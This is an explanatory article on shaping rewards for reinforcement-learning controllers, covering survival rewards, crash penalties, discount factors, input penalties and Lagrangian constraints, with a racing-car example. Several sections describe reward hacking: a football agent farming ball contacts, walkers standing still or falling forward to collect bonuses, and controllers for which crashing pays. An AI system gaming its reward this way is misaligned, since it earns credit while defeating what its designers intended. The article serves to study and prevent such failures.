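# Reward Shaping for Safe and Smooth Control by Reinforcement Learning

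## The parts of a reward function for a learned controller

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program steers a car, flies a drone or moves the joints of a robot, usually in simulation, and receives a number, called the reward, after each decision. Over many decisions, a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The method suits systems for which a good control law is hard to write by hand. Its weak point is the reward function, the rule that computes the reward, because a human designer still has to write it, and training does not encourage behavior that the designer forgets to reward.

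Most designers want a controller to meet several goals at once. A car, for example, should reach its destination without hitting a wall or wearing out its steering motor. Designers therefore build the reward function from several terms, one for each goal, and decide how much weight to give each term.

### States, actions and returns

The state of a system under control describes its condition at a given moment, such as a car's position, speed and heading. The controller usually has only an observation of the state from its sensors, which can be noisy and very incomplete. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image with a door in it, which could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different action. The policy, today usually a neural network, is the function that computes an action, or control input, from the observation.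 For a car, the action might be a steering angle. Control engineers use the older terms "controller" for the policy and "plant" for the environment, and they minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning maximises rewards.

Training proceeds in episodes. An episode starts from an initial state and ends when time runs out or the system enters a terminal state, such as a crash. Mathematically, a terminal state leads only back to itself and gives zero reward, so a crashed car receives no further reward. The two endings mean different things, and software distinguishes them. For example, Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, part of a widely used robot-learning library, has a failure term that ignores episodes that only ran out of time.

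What the training algorithm tries to increase is the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy's rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T makes the controller look about T steps ahead. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds and γ = 0.99 to about ten. When a car approaches a corner on a bad line, the choice of γ can determine whether the crash at the end counts while there is still time to steer.

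The most important algorithms for continuous control inputs are actor-critic methods, which train two kinds of network together. The critic learns to predict the return, and training shifts the parameters of the actor, which is the policy, towards actions with a higher predicted return. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) has one critic and a policy that gives a single action for each observation. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. It also updates the actor less often than the critics. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a policy that outputs probabilities. It makes an action more likely if the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and it limits how far one round of updates can usefully move the policy. These methods are still in use; for example, *A Unified Dynamics Framework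 for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) includes TD3 among its methods for an underwater robot that follows a pipeline.

### The usual terms

Robot-learning libraries treat the reward as a weighted sum of terms. In the library mjlab, according to its *Rewards* documentation, each term is a function that returns one number per step, and a negative weight makes the term a penalty. The same half-dozen terms recur under different names.

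| Term | Typical form | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Distance gained along the route since the last step, or closeness to a commanded speed | Getting the job done |
| Survival reward | A constant for every step without failure | Making a long, safe episode worth more than a short one |
| Crash penalty | A one-off negative reward on failure | Making the failure itself costly |
| Input penalty | Minus a constant times the squared control input | Saving energy and sparing the actuators |
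| Rate penalty | Minus a constant times the squared change in input since the last step | Discouraging jerks and tremor |
| Guidance | A bonus for states that the designer believes lie on the way to the goal | Speeding up learning when the task reward seldom arrives |

Few reward functions contain all six. The cart-pole exercise in Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based RL Environment*, in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, gives +1 for each step survived and −2 for failure, with a further penalty when the pole leans. Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks, rewards Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for surviving and for moving forward, and subtracts a control cost. Driving simulators emphasize progress more. The reward in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* includes the distance covered along the lane since the previous step and the speed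 as a fraction of 80 km/h. When the episode ends, a single bonus for arriving, or a single penalty for leaving the road or hitting something, replaces both.

Input and rate penalties are easy to confuse, but the libraries define them separately. Isaac Lab has one function that squares the action and another that squares the difference between the action and the previous one. mjlab also offers a penalty on how much that difference changes between steps, to reduce high-frequency jitter. Both libraries can also penalise the squared torque at the joints. This torque is what the motors deliver, and it need not be proportional to the policy's command.

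Some reward terms apply at every step and others only once, and this matters when the step length changes. By default, mjlab multiplies every term by the duration of a step so that a task yields the same return at 50 steps a second as at 200. This works for terms that apply continually, but it makes the penalty for a one-time event such as a crash depend on the simulation rate. A crash term with a weight of −100 subtracts 2 points at 50 steps a second and half a point at 200, while a second of survival adds the same reward at both rates.

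"Reward shaping" has a broad and a strict sense. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) treats it as the most common name for reward design in general and traces it to animal training, where supplementary rewards make a hard task easier to learn. Anyone who composes a reward from the terms in the table is shaping in this broad sense. In the strict sense, shaping adds to an existing task reward r. Murphy writes the new reward as r′ = r + F, where the shaping function F encodes the designer's prior knowledge about which states look promising. One can then ask whether F has changed which policy is best, and it provably has not if F is built from a potential. The question has no answer for a reward composed from scratch, because there is no earlier reward to compare it with and the sum of terms is the only definition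 of the task.

### What "smooth" can mean

Rough control wears out mechanical parts, wastes energy, and can endanger the hardware. Engineers may mean different properties by "smooth control", and a policy can have one without another.

Low control effort means that the inputs stay small, while temporal smoothness means that they change little from one time step to the next. If a car whose steering reaches 15 degrees either way holds a hard right turn, its steering is perfectly smooth in time because the angle never changes, but its squared input is 225 at every step, the maximum possible. If the car instead alternates between one degree left and one degree right at each step, its squared input is only 1, but its squared change is 4 each time and the steering motor moves constantly. The oscillating car therefore receives a much higher reward than the turning car under an input penalty, but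 a lower one under a rate penalty.

A policy is spatially smooth if similar observations produce similar control inputs. A common measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) paired temporal and spatial smoothness in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted spatial smoothness to protect against sensor noise and errors in the simulator.

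A short calculation by Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes the relation exact. Suppose the policy sees the state s plus some noise ε. Let J be the policy's Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to each input. The speed at which the action a changes then obeys

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

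The first term on the right depends on the policy's sensitivity only in the direction the state is moving, and it is the term that temporal smoothness addresses. The second term is the sensitivity in the worst possible direction multiplied by how fast the noise changes, and spatial smoothness addresses it. In a simulator without noise the second term is zero, which helps explain how a policy can act smoothly in simulation but shake on real hardware. Mysore and colleagues saw this with Neuroflight, an earlier neural controller for a racing drone. It followed the pilot's commands reasonably well in simulation, but on the physical drone its motor signals oscillated enough to overheat the motors or even make the drone unflyable.

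A spatially smooth policy has low sensitivity to changes in the observation in every direction, including those that occur from one step to the next, so it is also somewhat smooth in time. Ahn and colleagues note that the policy may also lose sharp reactions that it needs for a high return. Spatial smoothness does not rule out a sudden movement when the observation jumps. For example, a laser beam that sweeps past the corner of a hallway goes from a short reading to a long one in a single step, and a policy with a modest Lipschitz constant may still turn the wheel noticeably.

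To compare control signals, Mysore and colleagues split the signal into its frequencies and compute

Sm = (2 / (n·f)) · Σ Mᵢfᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude of the component with frequency fᵢ, n the number of components and f the sampling frequency. Lower is smoother. The hard right turn scores zero, since a constant has no oscillating part, so the score is blind to effort. It also grows with amplitude, which means that a tiny tremor gets a fairly good mark. Comparing scores between different tasks tells one little.

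### Local optima and reward hacking

A trained controller may misbehave because the search for a policy failed or because the reward function is wrong. It can be hard to tell which from the controller's behavior alone.

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy earns more. Training can get stuck at one because it improves a policy in small steps. Murphy notes that policy gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. Some rival methods can diverge, so this guarantee is useful, but it does not ensure that training finds the best policy. Mysore and colleagues saw what looked like a local optimum in a deliberately trivial task. The controller sees the gap between a current value and a goal, and its action is added to the current value, so the ideal action equals the gap. The trained policies behaved almost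 like an on-off switch, pushing hard one way and then the other, and the value oscillated around the goal. This behavior appeared early in training, and further training seemed unable to correct it.

Reward hacking means earning a high return through behaviour the designer did not want. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent gets a small bonus for contact with the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again for the whole match, because this earns a higher return than trying to win. The training algorithm worked correctly by finding a policy with a high return, but the reward function rewarded the wrong behaviour.

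If the designer can produce the wanted behaviour by other means, such as a hand-written controller or a human at the joystick, they can distinguish a stalled search from a faulty reward function by comparing that behaviour's return with the trained policy's under the same reward function. If the wanted behaviour has the higher return, the search has stalled, and more exploration or better guidance may help. If it has the lower return, longer training will only make the policy better at the wrong behaviour, and the reward function has to change. Some cases are mixed. For example, the football player may get stuck on touching the ball even when winning would give a higher return.

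### The racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, took the F1/10, a robot racing car at one-tenth scale, through the whole process from the choice of reward to an attempted proof of safety, which succeeded for some of their networks. The car was built for a university-style competition in which autonomous cars race around a track, and it can reach 40 miles an hour. In the study it drove much more slowly, around a square track of hallways with 90-degree right turns.

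The controller's only sensor is a lidar, which measures distance with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 beams spread over 270 degrees, with a usable range of 5 metres. That was far too many beams for the verification software, so the networks received only 21, 41 or 61. They did not receive the car's position, speed or heading. The network converts these distances into a steering angle ten times a second, and its last layer limits the angle to between −15 and 15 degrees. It controls only the steering. The throttle is constant and gives a top speed of about 2.4 metres a second, so the car travels up to 24 centimetres between decisions.

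Training took place on a mathematical model of the car, in which the heading turns at the rate

(v / 0.45) · tan δ

where v is the speed in metres a second, δ the steering angle and 0.45 metres the distance between the axles. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each, and Ivanov and colleagues trained them with both DDPG and TD3. The scenario for verification lasts seven seconds, or 70 decisions. The car starts somewhere within a 20-centimetre band in the middle of the hallway, reaches top speed, takes one turn and gets roughly halfway down the next hallway. It counts as safe if it never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall.

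The reward for each step is

r = 10 − 0.05δ²

with −100 if the car crashes. In turns the second term drops out and each step without a crash pays a flat 10. In the vocabulary of the table, 10 is a survival reward, 0.05δ² an input penalty and −100 a crash penalty. There is no progress term, and the constant throttle makes one less necessary, since the car cannot stay safe by standing still. There is no rate penalty or guidance either.

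Ivanov and colleagues included the survival reward "to enforce safe control" and the input penalty "to enforce smooth control", because they wanted policies that would be easier to verify as well as easier to train. They switched the penalty off during turns "to avoid a local optimum while training". The penalty applies directly to effort, so any gain in temporal or spatial smoothness is a side effect.

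The size of the input penalty depends on the unit of δ, because the penalty squares the steering angle. The paper gives steering angles in degrees for readability, while the model of the car takes radians, and the penalty is about 3,300 times larger in degrees. That makes it substantial next to the 10 points for survival, whereas in radians it would be almost nothing. As is common in the field, Ivanov and colleagues do not derive the values 10, 0.05 and −100.

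## Setting the survival reward and the crash penalty

The racing car receives 10 points for each step without a crash and loses 100 when it crashes. A crash also forfeits the survival rewards the car would have received afterward, and their discounted total is often larger than the crash penalty.

Leaving the input penalty aside, a car that never crashes collects 10 points a step for ever. The discounted sum is

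10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)

which comes to 1,000 points at γ = 0.99 and 100 points at γ = 0.9. If the car instead crashes 20 steps from now, it receives −100 at that step in place of 10, and nothing afterwards. Measured today, the crash costs

γ²⁰ · (100 + 10 / (1 − γ))

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of never crashing | 1,000 | 100 |
| Weight today of an event 20 steps ahead | 0.82 | 0.12 |
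| Lost survival reward, measured today | 818 | 12 |
| Crash penalty, measured today | 82 | 12 |
| Total cost of the crash, measured today | 900 | 24 |

Twenty steps take two seconds, and at top speed the car covers 4.8 metres in that time, nearly the full range of its lidar. With γ = 0.9, hitting a wall that has just come into range therefore lowers the discounted return by only 24 points.

That may be too little. The input penalty subtracts 11.25 points for each step at the full 15 degrees of steering. Suppose the car can avoid the wall only by steering at full lock for the next three steps. At γ = 0.9 this loses 30 points, so driving on and crashing gives the higher return. At γ = 0.99 the manoeuvre loses 33 points while crashing loses 900, and the car would have to hold full lock for 16 seconds before crashing became the better choice. A designer could keep γ = 0.9 and restore the 900-point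 loss by raising the crash penalty to about 7,300.

The survival reward and the crash penalty are largely interchangeable. If only a crash can end the episode, adding a survival reward of s per step ranks policies exactly as increasing the crash penalty by s/(1 − γ) does. At γ = 0.99, a survival reward of 10 per step with a crash penalty of 100 has the same best policies as no survival reward with a crash penalty of 1,100. Training may still differ between the two versions, and the choice matters more when episodes have a time limit.

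### When crashing pays

Trouble starts when the other terms outweigh the survival reward and the car loses points at every step. Crashing then stops the losses. A policy that loses c points a step for ever has a return of −c/(1 − γ), while crashing at once costs only the crash penalty P. Crashing is the better policy whenever

P < c / (1 − γ)

The racing car comes close to this. At full lock, with the input penalty on, each step yields 10 − 11.25 = −1.25 points. With γ = 0.99, circling at full lock forever would give a return of −125, so the car would do better to crash immediately for −100. With γ = 0.9, circling loses only 12.5 points, and the car would keep going. A high discount factor deters crashes when ordinary steps earn points, but it can make crashing the better choice when they lose points.

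The usual remedy is a survival reward large enough to keep the total reward for an ordinary step positive. *HuMBLE* (2026), on training humanoid robots from human motion, gives two reasons for its constant survival term: it discourages early termination and keeps the total reward positive. When a crash can end the episode, adding a constant to every reward favors policies that survive longer, because they collect it more times. In a task that never ends, the constant would not change how policies rank, because all of them would gain the same amount.

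Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact effect of adding a constant η to every step's reward. Suppose the episode stops at random, with probability 1 − γ at each step. When the return is scaled by 1 − γ, the constant adds η times the probability that the system survives until the random stop. So a designer who writes the reward as "1 minus effort", perhaps only to keep the numbers positive, has already included a reward for survival.

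Time limits need separate treatment, because the critic must not learn from an episode that merely ran out of time that the future is worthless. In actor-critic methods such as TD3, the critic's training target for a step is

y = r + γ · I · Q

where r is the reward just received, Q the critic's own estimate of the return from the next state, and I a switch. The switch is 0 if the next state is terminal and 1 otherwise. For a healthy car on its last step before the time limit, the right target at γ = 0.99 is 10 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 1,000. If the software sets the switch to 0, the target is 10. The car's observation contains distances and no clock, so the same view of a hallway now comes with a target of 1,000 in mid-episode and 10 at the end. The critic settles somewhere in between, which undervalues survival and makes every crash look cheaper than it is.

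Fabio Pardo and colleagues showed in 2018 that the correction helps, and Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested it in *Learning to Locomote*, using TD3 on simulated walking bodies. Keeping the switch at 1 for time limits improved results significantly, most of all for a four-legged body and a two-legged "cheetah", which reach the time limit more easily than the others.

### How large a penalty is large enough

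Designers mostly choose the crash penalty by intuition. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when a penalty guarantees that the best policy is safe.

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as those where the car touches a wall. From some states outside this set, failure is already unavoidable. For example, the racing car's tightest turn has a radius of about 1.7 metres, so if the car is heading straight for a wall half a metre away at top speed, no steering angle can prevent a crash. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A policy is safe if it always keeps the system inside the kernel.

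If the best achievable return is lower from every state outside the kernel than from every state inside it, leaving the kernel is never worthwhile and the best policy is safe. In discrete time, this condition needs a small adjustment for the reward of the step itself. A large enough crash penalty can always satisfy the condition, provided there is an upper limit T on the time to failure from any state outside the kernel. Every path from such a state ends in failure, so raising the penalty lowers the return from all of them. The best return from a state inside the kernel cannot fall below what a safe policy earns there, since a safe policy never incurs the penalty.

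From this, Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite penalty threshold above which the best policies are safe and are also the best of all safe policies for the original task. Raising the penalty further does not change these policies, so in this idealised setting it cannot be too large.

The threshold contains the factor 1/γᵀ, which grows exponentially with T. If a lost system can delay its failure by 50 steps, the factor is 1.7 at γ = 0.99 and 194 at γ = 0.9. A robot on a shelf shows the effect. It loses a point per unit of time while it is on the shelf, until it reaches the far end, and gains a point per unit of time while it is falling off. The reward is perverse by design, and only the penalty for hitting the ground makes the robot stay. For a fall that lasts one unit of time and a shelf that takes five to cross, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives these thresholds:

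| Time horizon of the controller | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 0.1 | about 4,400 |

The slight rise at the top of the table occurs because the negative rewards on the shelf count more when the controller has a longer horizon. The same thing happened with the circling car.

It therefore helps to penalise failure early. If one bad state inevitably leads to another, a penalty on the earlier state is discounted less. This would mean penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf.

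The other reward terms also affect how large the crash penalty must be. In a second example, a satellite with a weak thruster must neither fall to the planet nor drift out of radio range, and the discount factor is only 0.6. If the reward is 1 at the desired orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. When Massiani and colleagues instead rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, it also earned points in some states where it could no longer avoid failure, and the penalty had to reach 111. With a reward that subtracted a point for high speed and also subtracted the square of the thruster input, the penalty had to reach 136. Apart from the crash penalty, no step in either version gained or lost more than 2 points. A designer who adds an input penalty to a working reward function may therefore have to raise the crash penalty as well.

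A survival reward has the opposite effect. For a car that earns a flat 10 points on every step and has no other reward terms, the formula gives a threshold of −990 at γ = 0.99, so the car needs no crash penalty. The racing car's reward includes one because its input penalty could otherwise make crashing worthwhile.

### Why training cannot use an enormous penalty

The theorem describes the best policy when the system has no randomness and the returns are known exactly. A training algorithm has to estimate the returns with a neural network, and lowering the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states. Lost and viable states can be very similar, sometimes only a few centimetres apart. Massiani and colleagues state that their analysis no longer holds in this setting, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety. They expect the smallest penalty that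 suffices to work best in practice, because very large ones can cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

The reason may be that critics usually learn by reducing their squared prediction error. If a critic predicts 1,000 points and the car crashes, the error is 1,100 points with a penalty of 100 and 11,000 with a penalty of 10,000. The larger penalty makes the squared error a hundred times larger, while a good path through the hallway still earns only a few points more than a mediocre one. Rare crashes can then dominate the updates.

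Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular relative of TD3, gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions random, and a setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite crash penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe. But a large enough penalty makes fatal actions as rare as the designer wants, and a controller that always takes the policy's most probable action is then safe. The required penalty grows with the temperature, so a designer who changes one should revisit the other.

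Randomness in the system itself is harder to handle. If gusts or slippery patches can cause a failure from any state, the viability kernel in its strict sense is empty. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalties would then make the policy worse at its task, and suggest limiting the risk instead.

### Standing still for the survival reward

A robot being trained to walk can collect a survival reward by standing still. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated bodies by making random changes to the parameters of a linear policy and moving the parameters towards the changes that scored better. Several of the standard tasks gave a survival bonus, which was 5 points a step for the humanoid. The search found policies that made the bodies stand still for the full 1,000 steps. A humanoid that does this earns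 5,000 points, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright.

This also cast doubt on published results. Other researchers had counted the humanoid task as solved at 2,500 or 5,280 points, but a humanoid that stands still and topples forward at the end gets more than 5,000. Mania and colleagues raised the threshold to 6,000. They also subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. Their policies then scored more than 11,500 points, which shows that standing still had been a local optimum. Walking earned far more even with the bonus included, but the search had not found it.

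Removing the bonus does not always help. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D, a two-legged body that moves in a plane, using TD3 and survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5. They ran each setting ten times and evaluated all policies without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forward, which earns some points for speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, it balanced without taking a step.

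The two studies used different simulators and very different algorithms, so their results do not contradict each other. Mania and colleagues suspected that the designers of the tasks had added the bonus for policies with random actions, which keep moving whether or not movement is rewarded. Their own policies had no such randomness. Reda and colleagues also found that policies got stuck standing still more often when they commanded joint angles instead of torques, since a constant set of angles is enough to hold a pose. They avoided this by first training from a wider range of starting poses.

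A large survival reward can also make standing still the best policy outright, in which case a better search would not help. Suppose standing is perfectly safe and earns s per step, while walking earns an extra g per step but carries a probability q of falling at each step. Walking has the higher return only if

g > s · q · γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and one fall in 500 steps, walking is better than standing still only if its extra reward per step exceeds about a fifth of the survival reward. A walker that earns an extra 0.5 points per step for its speed should therefore walk if the survival reward is 1 and stand still if it is 5. A crash penalty also favors standing still, because it makes each fall reduce the return further.

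Both problems recur in later work. In the 2025 experiments of Massiani and colleagues, the one-legged Hopper faced a penalty of 500 for falling. As they raised SAC's temperature, training began to produce two kinds of policy: one hopped forward, and the other stood still and collected the survival reward. They call standing still "arguably the most robust behaviour", and it is the most robust under their test, which measures resistance to random disturbances. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated humanoid had to reach a target, and touching it counted as success. With a 32-layer network, the humanoid succeeded every time by lunging at full speed and collapsing on arrival, a counterpart to falling forward. Once the task required it to remain at the target, it slowed down as it approached and kept its balance.

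If the racing car's policy also controlled the throttle, it could park in the middle of the hallway and collect 10 points per step, unless another reward term rewarded movement.

### Stating a limit instead of a price

A crash penalty puts a price on failure. The designer can instead state how much failure is acceptable and let the training algorithm find the price. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps a separate account of costs, for example one point per collision. The task is to maximise the expected return while the expected total cost C stays below a limit d. Most methods turn this into a single objective:

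return − λ · (C − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it does the job of a penalty weight. After each round of policy updates, the algorithm adjusts it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

with a small step size η. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the policy becomes more careful. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls. A hand-picked survival reward is a multiplier of this kind too: in the theorem of Milosevic and colleagues, the constant η that rewards survival is exactly the multiplier of a constraint on the survival probability.

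Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints in deep learning generally. A limit such as "at most one collision in a hundred runs" has a meaning that people can check, whereas a penalty weight has none on its own. Designers often have to train repeatedly to find a suitable weight. In one of the paper's examples, shrinking a neural network to half its size, finding an acceptable weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method could do the job in one. The paper also argues that constraints make designers more accountable, because anyone can see when a limit is relaxed, while lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning.

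Weights also transfer badly between control tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The policy kept at least 75% of its unconstrained return up to a multiplier of 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit such as 0.5. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. But minimising cos x + c · sin x gives x = π/2 for every weight c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every weight above 1, which is stricter than necessary. A Lagrangian method found the right answer once the researchers added enough damping to the multiplier's updates.

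A related difficulty affects controllers. Massiani and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one that earns a point and ends in failure. The designer tolerates a small risk, which allows the risky action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of exactly 10 is compatible with this solution, but at that penalty every policy has the same return, including one that always fails. The best policy always fails if the penalty is slightly lower and never fails if it is slightly higher. An algorithm that adjusts the multiplier can easily oscillate around such a penalty.

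If the requirement is "no crashes at all", the limit is zero. The number of crashes can never fall below that limit, so the update rule can only raise the multiplier or leave it alone. The method then amounts to a crash penalty that grows until the crashes stop. The designer no longer has to search for the threshold, but the problems with large penalties return. Constraints are more useful when the designer can accept some amount of what is being limited, such as steering effort or time spent near a wall.

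### How well learned multipliers work

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a learned multiplier led to fewer and smaller violations than several fixed ones, even though some of the fixed values were close to the learned ones.

The broadest recent test is less favourable. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with PPO in 2,480 runs on eight standard tasks, in which simulated robots either avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit. They first used 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between return and cost. For two cost limits per task, they then compared the most suitable fixed multiplier with two automatic rules: the simple update above, and a PID rule from control engineering, which can also react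 to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing.

None of the three was consistently best. Over the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost exceeded the limit in 4 cases with the simple update, in 7 with the PID rule and in 7 with the fixed multiplier. The simple update exceeded the limit only slightly, for example with a cost of 25.5 against a limit of 25. The PID rule sometimes exceeded it by more. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID rule had a cost of 27 and a return of 22, while the simple update stayed within the limit but had a return of less than 7. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of the PID rule, with the rate-of-change part switched off, so it might do better if the designer tuned it.

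Other recent papers mostly agree on the weakness but propose different fixes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillations and frequent violations of both the simple and the PID rule to sensitive settings and the multiplier's delayed response. Their replacement estimates and compensates for disturbances, and it reduced violations by up to 74%. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports oscillating multipliers in methods that learn from stored past experience, a family that includes DDPG and TD3. Its method adds a quadratic penalty to form an augmented Lagrangian, and it met the cost limit on every task tested. But according to *CSPO* (2026), augmented Lagrangians can also oscillate in deep reinforcement learning, and the weight of the quadratic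 term often needs careful tuning for each task.

Milosevic and colleagues avoid the learned multiplier where they can. In their method, a violation reduces the reward for that step and also lowers the discount factor, so a small violation acts like a small chance of the episode ending in a crash. This was enough, without adjusting a multiplier, for a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles and a reward of 1 minus effort. The best match to a natural human gait came after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an earlier specialised method. The method does not suit every cost, because it does not track how much of a budget the system has already used. It also gives no hard guarantee for individual actions.

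Learned multipliers give no such guarantee either. The constraint applies to the expected cost, so a policy can meet it on average and still crash from a particular starting position, which formal verification has to rule out. Spoor and colleagues also found that results varied so much across ten training runs that a method within the limit on average could still produce individual policies that broke it. They ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, but designers would again have to choose that limit by trial and error.

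## Penalising control inputs

The survival reward and the crash penalty depend only on whether the car hits a wall, so a car that weaves down the hallway, steering fully left and then fully right, earns the same 10 points a step as one that drives straight. An input penalty makes driving straight earn more. Trained policies often use the strongest inputs available when there is no such penalty, and in many tasks those inputs are the best ones.

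### Why extreme inputs win

Suppose the input acts on the system linearly, so that twice the throttle gives twice the acceleration, and the reward depends only on the state. An extra unit of input then changes the future return by an amount w, which depends on the state but not on the input. The best input u maximises w · u. If u must lie between −1 and 1, the best input is 1 when w is positive and −1 when w is negative. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. An example is a thermostat that runs the heating either at full power or not at all.

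*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) derives this from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, and adds a cost for the input. If the cost is |u|, the best input is zero while w lies between −1 and 1, and jumps to a limit outside that range ("bang-off-bang"). If the cost is u², the best input is w/2, clipped to the limits. Only the squared cost produces graded inputs. When w changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the input moves from 0.005 to −0.005 under a squared cost, but from one limit to the other if there is no cost.

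The racing car is close to this linear case because its turning rate is proportional to tan δ, which stays within 3% of a straight line up to 15 degrees. But its survival reward is flat. Many steering angles are equally safe in the middle of a hallway, so w is zero and the theory does not determine the angle. The critic's estimate is never exactly flat, however, and training that follows a slight slope in it can still push the steering to a limit.

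Seyde and colleagues also tested how far trained policies follow the theory. A policy for continuous inputs usually outputs a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, from which the algorithm draws the input. They replaced it with a distribution over only two values, the lower and upper limits of each input. They trained both kinds of policy with four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. The two-value policies generally did as well as the Gaussian ones. On several walking and running tasks, the Gaussian policies mostly chose values near the limits, even though they could choose any value. In a cart-pole task that penalises inputs, the Gaussian policy swung the pole up with extreme inputs and then balanced it with inputs near zero. The two-value policy also balanced the pole, but it kept incurring the penalty because it had no small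 inputs to choose from.

The coin-toss policies coped equally well with noisy and delayed sensors. Seyde and colleagues suggest that a robot's body smooths out rapid switching. On real hardware, the switching would still wear out the motors, and the return in these tasks does not include that wear.

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026), in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, compared six methods on eight tasks from the same suite. Their own method, which chooses among up to nine values per input, had the best average return on four tasks but finished 3.4% below a bang-bang policy on Walker Run. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) tested the idea that SAC policies have trouble reaching the input limits because the function that bounds their output flattens out there. On a task where bang-bang control is best, ordinary SAC already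 used inputs up to about 97% of the limit, and the main difficulty was timing the switches.

### A worked example

The effect of a squared penalty is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Let x be an error that the controller should remove, such as a cart's distance from its mark. The input u shifts it directly, so that the next error is

x′ = x + u

The penalty at each step is x² + ρu², where ρ is the weight of the input term u². The controller minimises the total penalty over all future steps, without discounting.

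In problems of this kind, called linear-quadratic, the lowest achievable total cost from x has the form Px² for some number P. It must equal the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from the next state:

Px² = min over u of [x² + ρu² + P(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2ρu + 2P(x + u) = 0, and therefore

u = −Kx, with K = P/(ρ + P)

Putting this input back into the equation gives P = 1 + ρP/(ρ + P), which simplifies to

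P² = P + ρ

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. Its positive solution is P = (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))/2. The gain K is the controller's slope and also its Lipschitz constant. A fraction 1 − K of the error remains after each step.

| Weight ρ | P | Gain K | Error left after one step | Steps until less than 10% is left | Total squared input from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.916 | 8% | 1 | 0.85 |
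| 1 | 1.62 | 0.618 | 38% | 3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 0.270 | 73% | 8 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 10.51 | 0.095 | 90% | 24 | 0.05 |

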